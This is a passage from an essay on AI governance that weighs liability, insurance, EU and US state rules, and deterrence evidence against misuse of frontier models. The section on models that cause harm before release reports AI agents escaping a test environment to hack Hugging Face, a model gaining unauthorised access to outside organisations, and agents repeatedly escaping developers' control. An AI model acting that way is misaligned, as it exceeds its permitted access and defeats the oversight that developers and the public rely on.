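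This example shows the danger clearly but makes a weaker case for restricting the software, because the researchers had built MegaSyn from publicly available data and code, and a capable chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who could do harm. They also think that controls on chemicals and on companies that synthesise them probably matter more, since a list of molecules is harmless until someone makes one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly prefer controls on laboratory supplies.

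The argument for restricting capabilities is even weaker for spear phishing, which means tricking a particular person with a tailored message. A bank's real warning and a criminal's forgery of it can look alike, so a model that refused to write fraudulent emails would often refuse legitimate ones. Anderljung and Hazell expect better email defences to help most, supplemented by developers logging suspicious requests and cutting off users who keep making them.

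The paper dates from 2023, and its criticisms of clumsy filters concern the systems of that time. It ends with a call for empirical estimates of the trade-off. Those estimates matter more than the age of the examples because the formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. The effect of restrictions on misuse is especially uncertain. If widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, restricting the best models mainly delays misuse. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix software or stockpile vaccines.

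### Making developers pay enough

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance and tort law, agrees that current liability law gives AI companies too little reason to be careful, but he would strengthen that law. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous and applies strict liability to them.

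Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when the technology is new and the developer has most of the information. But strict liability does not help with the $100 billion example, because the company still has only $1 billion. In Shavell's model, strict liability does worse than negligence when assets are low, although the model assumes courts know what proper care is.

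In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil argued for letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation to reflect the much larger disaster the company had risked. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe through these smaller cases, while it still existed and had money.

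Suppose the $5 million precaution would also remove a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm. Ordinary compensation for that accident would raise the company's expected liability only from $100,000 to $200,000. But if the court would also award punitive damages of more than $480 million, expected liability would exceed the cost of the precaution, and the company would take it. The company could pay such an award out of its $1 billion.

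That solution works only if the smaller accident is fairly likely. Since the company can never lose more than $1 billion, a $5 million precaution pays only if it reduces the chance of a ruinous judgment by at least 1 in 200. The near misses would therefore have to be about fifty times as likely as the catastrophe. If they were only ten times as likely, no award, however large, would make the precaution worthwhile for the company. Weil concedes in a discussion of his proposal that liability is unlikely to deter sufficiently if the disaster would probably come without such near misses. A deliberate release of a pathogen might well happen without a near miss beforehand.

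Punitive damages might also lead companies to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger risk. Weil would therefore allow them only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. A court would have to decide how closely the two were connected, and it would have no past catastrophe to use as evidence.

The other main proposal is compulsory insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that legislatures require it for training and deploying advanced AI systems. He also proposes that part of any punitive damages go into an AI safety fund, and that legislatures announce the rules before the first case. By February 2026, he wanted the required coverage to increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a seminar announcement from Harvard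 College (2026).

Full insurance would solve the problem in this example if the insurer could check whether the company took the precaution. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $10 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so the company would spend the $5 million. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to reduce risk. The premium would be the same either way, and the company would no longer risk losing even its own $1 billion.

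The insurer also has to be able to pay. An insurer with $20 billion would itself be judgment-proof, so its expected loss on the policy would be only $2 million. If competition pushed the premium down to that level, the insured company would save money by buying the policy and skipping the precaution. Weil recognises that some risks are uninsurable and relies on punitive damages for those, which again raises the question of near misses.

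Compulsory insurance is also partly a restriction on access. If no insurer would cover a model, nobody could lawfully train it, even if they had never done any harm. Weil's proposal differs from a licensing system mainly in who makes the decision. An insurer stands to lose money if it is too lenient and to lose a customer if it is too strict. A government licensing office faces these pressures less directly, though it may be better informed about threats to national security.

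Liability for developers can help even against attackers who ignore threats, because it deters the supplier instead, as with gun dealers. A developer that had to pay for its customers' attacks would have reason to check customers' identities, refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. Liability works only if the developer has money to lose and still controls its model, so it would do little about a small group with few assets that publishes a dangerous model's parameters.

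## Laws that set duties by capability and enforce them by penalties

Most laws that restrict a dangerous technology rely on both deterrence and incapacitation. Legislators use a technology's capability to decide whether a law covers it, and then threaten violators with fines or prison. Even an outright ban, like the one on machine guns, relies on such a threat.

### Why a ban depends on suppliers

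On 2 December 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Nobody may sell, put into service or use such a system in the EU, and a company that does risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. On the first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

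A teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate may not know about the ban, or may assume that nobody will catch him. He will probably not get one, though, if app stores and search engines stop leading him to apps that make them. The ban incapacitates him only by deterring the companies that run those stores and search engines.

Like gun dealers, these companies are easy to find, have a lot to lose, and gain little from any one app. If a store would earn €100,000 from an app, a one in ten chance of a €10 million fine has an expected cost of €1 million, ten times what the store would earn. The app's developer may earn much more from it, and may be anonymous, abroad or broke, in which case nobody can collect a fine.

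A ban also works better when there are few suppliers, because a single software seller who ignores it can serve everyone. If each supplier independently has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 77 per cent with five suppliers and below 1 per cent with a hundred.

Once a model's parameters are public, deterring suppliers achieves little and Beccaria's objection to weapons laws applies again. But training a new frontier model takes so much money and hardware that few companies can do it, and recent AI laws put their main duties on those companies.

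### The EU's test for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights.

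A model can enter the stricter class by showing "high impact capabilities" in technical tests and benchmarks, or by the Commission deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. When deciding, the Commission can consider the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to its guidance.

Tests take time and developers can dispute the results, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. Developers can usually tell in advance that they will cross the threshold, because they have to plan how they use their hardware. They must notify the Commission's AI Office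 within two weeks of crossing it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but may argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for developers in the stricter class. These developers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks; report and address serious incidents; and keep the model secure.

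A developer that meets these duties does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can still request safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This second power is the part of the Act closest to incapacitation, because it would take the model away from harmless and harmful users alike. But the Commission can only request a recall, which the developer itself would carry out. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

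### What a 3 per cent fine is worth

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, ignored a request under Article 93 or refused access to a model for evaluation.

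For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If the company could save $200 million by leaving out a safeguard that the Act requires, and it cares only about money, leaving it out pays unless the chance of the full fine exceeds one in six.

If the Commission has an even chance of discovering the omission, a 60 per cent chance of then proving negligence and an 80 per cent chance of winning in court, the overall chance of a fine is 24 per cent, which is enough to deter the company. But 3 per cent is the maximum, and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. If it would impose only half the maximum, the expected fine falls to $144 million and the company saves money by breaking the law. If exposure would also cost the company $800 million in lost business, though, the full fine would deter it at any chance above one in ten.

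The Act avoids much of the judgment-proof problem because the Commission can fine a company for the omission before anyone suffers harm. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, which helps with smaller companies, for which 3 per cent might be trivial. A start-up with only €1 million in the bank still couldn't pay €15 million.

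### Models that cause harm before release

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The first hard case involves models that companies were still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office then requested information from both companies, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover testing at all because it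 exempts research.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who read the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Under this reading, the Act does not penalize a company for a badly sealed test environment until something escapes from it. The threat of a penalty could still make companies more careful, since they cannot know which leak will reach Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

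### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three put their main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Maximum civil penalty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
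| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. The state's main concern is catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines partly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

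These are mainly duties to assess risks and disclose the results. None of the three laws requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model. California penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, according to a California Legislature analysis. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help make biological weapons, releasing one would be a violation. The law therefore makes such commitments enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

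The penalties are far smaller than the cost of serious safeguards. If a company saved $200 million by ignoring its framework and was certain to pay $1 million for each violation, it would have to commit 200 violations before the penalties matched the saving. A $1 million penalty can, however, deter a company from skipping a $100,000 report if the chance of paying it is above one in ten.

Legislators in both states reduced the original penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. In March 2026, New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The final version of the New York law also dropped a proposal for independent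 audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

The law Illinois passed in July 2026 requires audits, which the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In Becker's terms, an audit raises the probability of detection without changing the penalty. Even if detection were certain, the expected sanction for a first violation would be no more than $1 million, so the audits will probably matter more for what they reveal to customers, courts and other regulators.

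Supporters of the California approach would say that disclosure matters more than the size of the fine. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, because companies have to disclose what they know and officials can check it. I think this is a good defence of disclosure as a first step, but it doesn't show that small penalties will make a company disclose something that could cost it billions.

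California's SB 53 was in its first year when the Hugging Face attack happened, but it did not cover the attack (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the narrowing a mistake. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

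In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than eighty times during testing. The court might count violations differently, but eighty by each of the two named defendants would bring only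 $400,000 in penalties. The state also wants an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Why use both

Shavell found it usually best to combine regulation with liability. Suppose, for example, that two AI developers can each do no testing, basic testing for $10 million or thorough testing for $30 million. The expected harm from the safer developer is $40 million with no testing, $20 million with basic testing and $15 million with thorough testing. For the riskier developer, the figures are $200 million, $100 million and $40 million. The total of testing costs and expected harm is lowest when the safer developer does basic testing and the riskier one does thorough testing.

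A regulator who cannot tell the safer developer from the riskier one has to set one standard for both. Courts can tell them apart after an accident, but some victims never find out who harmed them, so on average each developer pays for only 40 per cent of the harm it does. Under liability alone, the riskier developer still tests thoroughly, but the safer one skips testing because basic testing would cost it $10 million and save it only $8 million in damages.

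| Policy | Safer developer | Riskier developer | Total cost of testing and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No testing | Thorough testing | $110 million |
| Basic standard alone | Basic testing | Basic testing | $140 million |
| Thorough standard alone | Thorough testing | Thorough testing | $115 million |
| Basic standard and liability | Basic testing | Thorough testing | $100 million |

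The combination does best because the standard stops the safer developer from doing too little, and liability gives the riskier one a reason to do more. If developers paid for only 20 per cent of the harm, the riskier developer would also stop at basic testing. The combination would then cost $140 million, and the government should require thorough testing from both. The standard should therefore be stricter when liability is weaker.

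The state AI laws fit this theory only partly, because they mostly require documents rather than the precautions that Shavell's standard requires. The $500 million revenue threshold also conflicts with the theory, which implies that companies with few assets need the strictest regulation. The threshold does spare small companies the paperwork, and few of them can afford to train a frontier model anyway, though more will be able to if training becomes cheaper.

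### Thresholds that go out of date

The number of training operations measures capability only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would fall well below the EU's fixed threshold while being just as dangerous. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push many ordinary models above the threshold.

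Developers can also copy capability cheaply through distillation, using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act covered a distilled model if the computation cost more than $5 million, compared with $100 million for other frontier models.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware, which it can do without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such a model may still pose this risk through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model to extend what it can do.

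California's process for updating its law is weaker. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

Both answers depend on officials noticing in time. In July 2026, the EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. An outdated threshold is less serious when officials can designate individual models, as long as the developer still controls the model.

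## How people have responded to threats and to losing the means

A fine of 3 per cent of turnover prevents harm only if it changes how the company behaves, and a thirty-year minimum sentence must likewise change how a robber behaves. In Becker's model, a government can raise the expected sanction by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. Criminologists have compared the two for decades, mostly for ordinary crime, and have found much better evidence that catching more offenders deters crime than that harsher punishment does.

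### Certainty and severity

*Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists by the Carnegie Mellon criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that increases in police presence consistently deter crime, whether a city hires more officers or redeploys the ones it has. Lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Nagin thought the studies of capital punishment provided no useful information about whether it deters crime. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers of another of Nagin's 2013 essays, the US National Institute of Justice called the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

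"Certainty" here mainly means the chance of arrest. In a 2017 chapter, Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught is what deters crime, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*. Becker's p is the chance of conviction, which also depends on prosecutors and courts.

Becker could explain why offenders would respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity only by assuming that they like taking risks. Nagin's 2017 chapter, also called *Deterrence*, offers another explanation: getting caught brings informal penalties, such as other people's disapproval. Suppose an accountant tempted to commit fraud has a one in ten chance of being caught. The legal penalty would cost him $100,000, and losing his job and reputation would cost another $300,000, so the expected cost of the fraud is $40,000.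 Doubling the chance of capture raises the expected cost to $80,000, but doubling the legal penalty raises it only to $50,000. He would respond more to the first change even if he had no taste for risk.

Later reviewers mostly agree about the certainty of punishment but disagree about its speed. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In a 2017 chapter, Nagin is less sure about speed, because people always benefit from postponing a fine, but someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

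Durlauf and Nagin argue that deterrence can hardly justify long mandatory sentences, such as those under California's Three Strikes Law. David Roodman, who reviewed the evidence for a grant-making foundation, was more sceptical still, as the title *Deterrence Is De Minimis* (Roodman 2017) suggests. The cheapest policy in Becker's model, which is to punish rarely but very severely, would therefore probably deter few people from misusing AI.

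These findings mostly concern increases in existing punishments. They do not imply that robbery would stay at the same level if it carried no penalty. With a new technology, a legislature may be creating the first penalty, as the UK did for image models made to produce child abuse material, and a first penalty could deter more people than adding five years to a twenty-year sentence.

### Separating fear of prison from time in prison

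Police presence might reduce crime because people fear arrest, or because the police arrest more people and some of them go to prison. The effect of longer sentences is ambiguous in the same way. If a state increases the sentence for robbery from four years to nine and robberies fall, the longer sentence may have deterred some would-be robbers, while others may still be in prison.

Kessler and Levitt (1999), in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, found a way to separate the two effects. Suppose a new law lengthens a four-year sentence for robbery. For the first four years, a robber convicted under the new law would have been in prison under the old one too, so any fall in robbery that the law causes during those years must come from deterrence. Incapacitation can add to the fall only from the fifth year.

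Kessler and Levitt applied this reasoning to California's Proposition 8, which voters passed in 1982. It lengthened sentences for people who committed certain serious crimes and already had a qualifying criminal record. They estimated that the law reduced the crimes it covered by 4 per cent in the first year and 8 per cent after three years. By the seventh year the reduction had reached 20 per cent, according to *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The reduction would be expected to grow in this way if incapacitation had begun to work, though deterrence might also grow as more people learn of the new sentences.

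The estimates seem to depend a good deal on the method of analysis. In an earlier working paper, Kessler and Levitt estimated that crimes covered by the law fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year and by roughly 20 to 40 per cent after three years, compared with crimes it did not cover.

Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, challenged even the smaller figures. Using more complete data, they found that crime in California had started to fall before the law took effect and did not fall faster afterwards. If the crimes covered by the law were already falling faster than other crimes, comparing the two groups would credit the law with a decline that would have happened anyway. The earlier decline would not undermine the comparison if both groups had been falling equally fast.

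Kessler and Piehl found that after Proposition 8, sentences also grew longer for similar crimes that the law did not cover, which they attributed to prosecutors seeking the heaviest punishment available. The law therefore affected the comparison crimes too. If longer sentences deter, those crimes should also have fallen, and the original study would have underestimated the effect.

The study's reasoning is still sound, but California's experience is weak evidence that longer sentences deter crime. Even if the 8 per cent reduction were undisputed, 92 of every 100 crimes would still occur, and so small a reduction would offer little protection if the crime were releasing a pathogen.

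### Ignorance, impatience and overconfidence

Longer sentences may deter so little partly because people do not think about them. In a survey of convicted offenders that the economist David Anderson published in 2002, 35 per cent had not considered the likely punishment before committing the crime. The survey leaves out everyone the threat stopped, so it probably makes deterrence look weaker than it is.

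People who do know the sentence may care much less about its later years. Suppose, for example, that a robber faces a minimum of thirty years if he uses a machine gun and five if he uses an ordinary gun. If he minds each year in prison 5 per cent less than the year before, thirty years is about three and a half times as bad for him as five. If he minds each year only half as much as the one before, thirty years is only about 3 per cent worse than five, because nearly all the pain he takes into account comes in the first few years. In that case, the other twenty-five years would deter him very little and cost taxpayers a lot.

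Other offenders know the penalty but don't expect to be caught. A penalty just above $2 million would deter the voice-cloning fraudster if he knew that his chance of conviction was one in ten. If he believes it is one in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. If he is certain that nobody will catch him, no penalty is large enough. A few successful frauds could easily make him that confident.

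Visible enforcement gets around some of these problems. A driver who doesn't know the maximum fine will still slow down when he sees a police car. An AI service might achieve the same effect by quickly warning misusers or suspending their accounts, so that they know someone is watching.

Impulsiveness is also less of an obstacle to deterring technological crime than to deterring bar fights. Someone who adapts an AI model for fraud may spend weeks on it, which gives him plenty of time to consider the risk of prison. But he can still be overconfident about escaping detection the whole time, particularly if he runs an open-weight model at home.

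### Whether companies are easier to deter

Researchers have found surprisingly little firm evidence that large companies fit Becker's model better than burglars do. Companies ought to fit it better, because they have lawyers who know the penalties and accountants who can work out what a future fine is worth today.

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched for all studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect corporate crime, and found 265 that qualified. They could calculate an average effect for 19 of 40 possible categories of intervention and study. Most of the averages pointed towards less crime but were not statistically significant, and some pointed towards more.

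Laws had a modest deterrent effect on companies, but only in cross-sectional studies, which compare companies or places at one point in time. It is hard to tell from such studies whether strict laws reduce corporate crime or places with little corporate crime tend to pass strict laws. Punitive sanctions also tended to deter, though few of the results were significant. Only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect, and only on individuals. Less rigorous studies were more likely to find that an intervention worked.

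Two years later, much the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a narrower analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies. They found that regulatory policy was the only single type of measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that effect varied with the type of study. The earlier review had found a consistent effect on individuals and none on companies. Together, the results suggest that inspections have some effect, but the data are too sparse to show whose behaviour they change.

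Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended an approach similar to police strategies against gang violence and to "responsive regulation", in which an agency starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company keeps breaking the rules. The evidence is getting old, since the 2014 review covered studies found by the summer of 2012. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan for updating the review.

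Companies may respond to threats even when studies find no deterrent effect. Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders are generally unlikely to be caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Suppose a company saves $500,000 by breaking a rule and has a 5 per cent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is only $50,000, so it breaks the rule. If the legislature doubles the fine, the expected fine rises to $100,000, and the company still gains by breaking the rule. A researcher studying the increase would find no deterrence, even though the company had weighed the expected fine against the savings, as Becker supposed.

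California's small penalties for AI developers could easily produce such a result. The EU's much larger fines would be a better test, but they are too new to have provided one.

Even a large fine on a company may not influence the person who makes the decision. A manager who skips a safety test can collect a bonus this year and be working somewhere else by the time the company pays. Holding managers personally responsible would help if investigators could find out who made each decision.

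### When the suppliers close

The best evidence about removing the means comes from illegal drugs. Methamphetamine producers need precursors, chemicals that become part of the drug and often also have lawful uses. In mid-1995, the US government sharply cut the supply of precursors by acting against companies that diverted them to illegal producers. Because the cut was large and abrupt, researchers could compare the market before and after, which is much harder when enforcement tightens gradually.

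*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and use of the drug among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray report in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (2025) that hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change. This makes it less likely that something else was reducing drug use in general. But a federal law tightening control of precursors also dates from 1995, and other studies credit it with a similar fall in Californian admissions. It is difficult to say how much each contributed.

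The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, arrests and hospital admissions had nearly recovered within eighteen. If admissions halved and then rose steadily over those eighteen months, the intervention prevented about four and a half months' worth of them. That benefited the people who stayed out of hospital, but the effect was temporary, and the government would have to find new suppliers to close to repeat it.

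Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 attempts to control drug precursors and similar chemicals, and judged 14 of the attempts effective and 23 ineffective. Both attempts that closed companies worked, as did five of the ten aimed at wholesalers, but only seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales did. Some effects lasted much longer than those of the 1995 closures.

| Restriction | Main effect | How long it lasted |
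|---|---|---|
| Closure of methamphetamine precursor suppliers, US, 1995 | Hospital admissions down 50% | Up to about 18 months |
| Wholesale controls, US, 1989 | Heroin price up 93% | 2 to 5 years |
| Wholesale controls, US, 1989 | Cocaine price up 36% | 1 to 2 years |
| Control of a substitute chemical used for cocaine, US, 2006 | Cocaine price up 100%, use in the past year down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
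| Closure of a pharmaceutical company, Mexico, 2007 | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56% | Until 2008 |
| State limits on pharmacy sales, US, 2004–2006 | Illegal laboratories down 36%, no change in price or use | No sign of a shortage |

Giommoni and colleagues found that disruption usually lasted longer for cocaine and heroin than for methamphetamine. This is surprising because Dobkin and Nicosia credited their result to a "highly concentrated" supply of precursors and thought it might be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin, whose sources were less centralised (quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*). Cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternatives than methamphetamine producers, who can fairly easily move their operations or switch to other chemicals. The 2006 rule may have worked so well because it restricted a direct substitute for a chemical that was already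 controlled.

The long-lasting effects need confirmation, though. The same three researchers wrote three of the four studies of cocaine and heroin. Giommoni and colleagues call some of the findings remarkable and suggest checking them abroad, because if a US rule disrupted cocaine production, other countries that import cocaine from South America should have seen shortages too. They also saw a high risk in seven of the 26 studies that unrelated events had influenced the results.

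### How producers adapt

State limits on pharmacy sales of methamphetamine ingredients show how a restriction can remove the means from some people without reducing the harm. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared US states that introduced the limits at different times and estimated that the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 per cent. But large producers did not buy their ingredients in local pharmacies, and people used as much of the drug as before.

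Giommoni and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr which found that precursor controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the US. Imports from Mexico, however, offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase the controls would otherwise have caused.

The Czech Republic restricted retail sales of methamphetamine precursors in 2009. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták found no fall in arrests or poisonings, but they found that organised crime groups and foreign nationals were becoming more involved in a market of mostly small producers. A restriction can therefore drive out amateurs and leave the market to people who are better at evading the law.

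The 2025 review includes no studies of fentanyl, and the latest restriction it covers dates from about 2010. Since then, producers have had chemicals designed to fall outside the rules. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) describes a fentanyl supply chain running from overseas chemical suppliers to Mexican laboratories, in which traffickers respond to controls by mislabelling shipments, changing routes and bribing officials.

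The studies also do not establish how far a restriction depends on enforcement. A supplier might stop selling because the rules make it inconvenient or because it fears prosecution, and Giommoni and colleagues found that none of the studies examined this in depth. The shortages are therefore evidence that restricting suppliers can incapacitate producers, but not that governments can do so without deterring anyone.

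### A group that punishment did not stop

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, is a standard example of a group that the threat of punishment failed to stop. Its members killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Japan had the death penalty at the time of both attacks, and it executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

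The behaviour of the sect's leaders fits a belief that punishment was very unlikely about as well as it fits indifference to punishment. Members of the sect had murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989, and the police did not solve the case until 1995. After several years without being caught, the leaders had some reason to expect that they would escape punishment again.

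The sect's leaders expected police raids on its premises and ordered the subway attack at least partly to disrupt the investigation. A sudden rise in the chance of arrest can give a group that already has a weapon a reason to use it sooner.

Technical failure limited the damage much more than the law did. The sect had plenty of money and several trained scientists but lacked the competence to do what its leaders wanted. It tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. The subway attack killed far fewer people than it might have. Japan did not specifically outlaw making and possessing sarin until April 1995, a month after the attack.

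Aum Shinrikyo's incompetence does not prove that other groups would fail. But if its main obstacle was a lack of skill, an AI model that could supply that skill would remove the obstacle. Restricting such a model by law would preserve an obstacle that existed in 1995 without any legal restriction.

### Who responds, and for how long

Threats work best on people who think they will probably be caught and who have a job, a business or a reputation to lose. Most ordinary users of AI fit this description, as long as the developer or the police can trace what they do. Established AI companies probably fit it too, though the evidence suggests that regular inspections deter companies better than larger maximum penalties do. Threats work poorly on people who feel sure they won't be caught and hardly at all on people who expect to die, and longer sentences do little to change that.

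Cutting off supply can affect all of these people, but in the drug markets the effect usually lasted months or a few years, and it may be weaker for AI. Methamphetamine producers need fresh chemicals for every batch, so closing a supplier interrupts production even for established producers. A model on a developer's own servers is similar because its users need continued access. An open-weight model needs no further supply, so removing it from the internet would stop some new users but nobody who had already downloaded it.

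## How well capability predicts harm

A government that restricts a model because of its capabilities assumes that people would otherwise use it to do harm. For that to happen, someone has to want to misuse the model, its safeguards have to fail, and the attempt has to succeed. A capability test measures what the model can do, but does not measure whether these conditions will be met.

### Marginal risk

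Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could do with tools already available. In a hypothetical example, a million people use a model and ten of them are malicious. Each of the ten has a 1 per cent chance of using it to cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A ban would cost the other 999,990 users $500 million, or about $500 each.

If the ten cannot do the harm without the model, the ban prevents $1 billion of harm at a cost of $500 million. It then passes Shavell's test for restraint, which requires the expected harm to exceed the cost of preventing it. But if they could do 90 per cent of the harm with other tools, the ban prevents only $100 million of harm at the same cost. It breaks even when half the harm depends on the model.

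The model would get the same score on a capability test in all three cases. To estimate its marginal risk, an evaluator has to give the same tasks to people with older models, or with only a search engine and a textbook.

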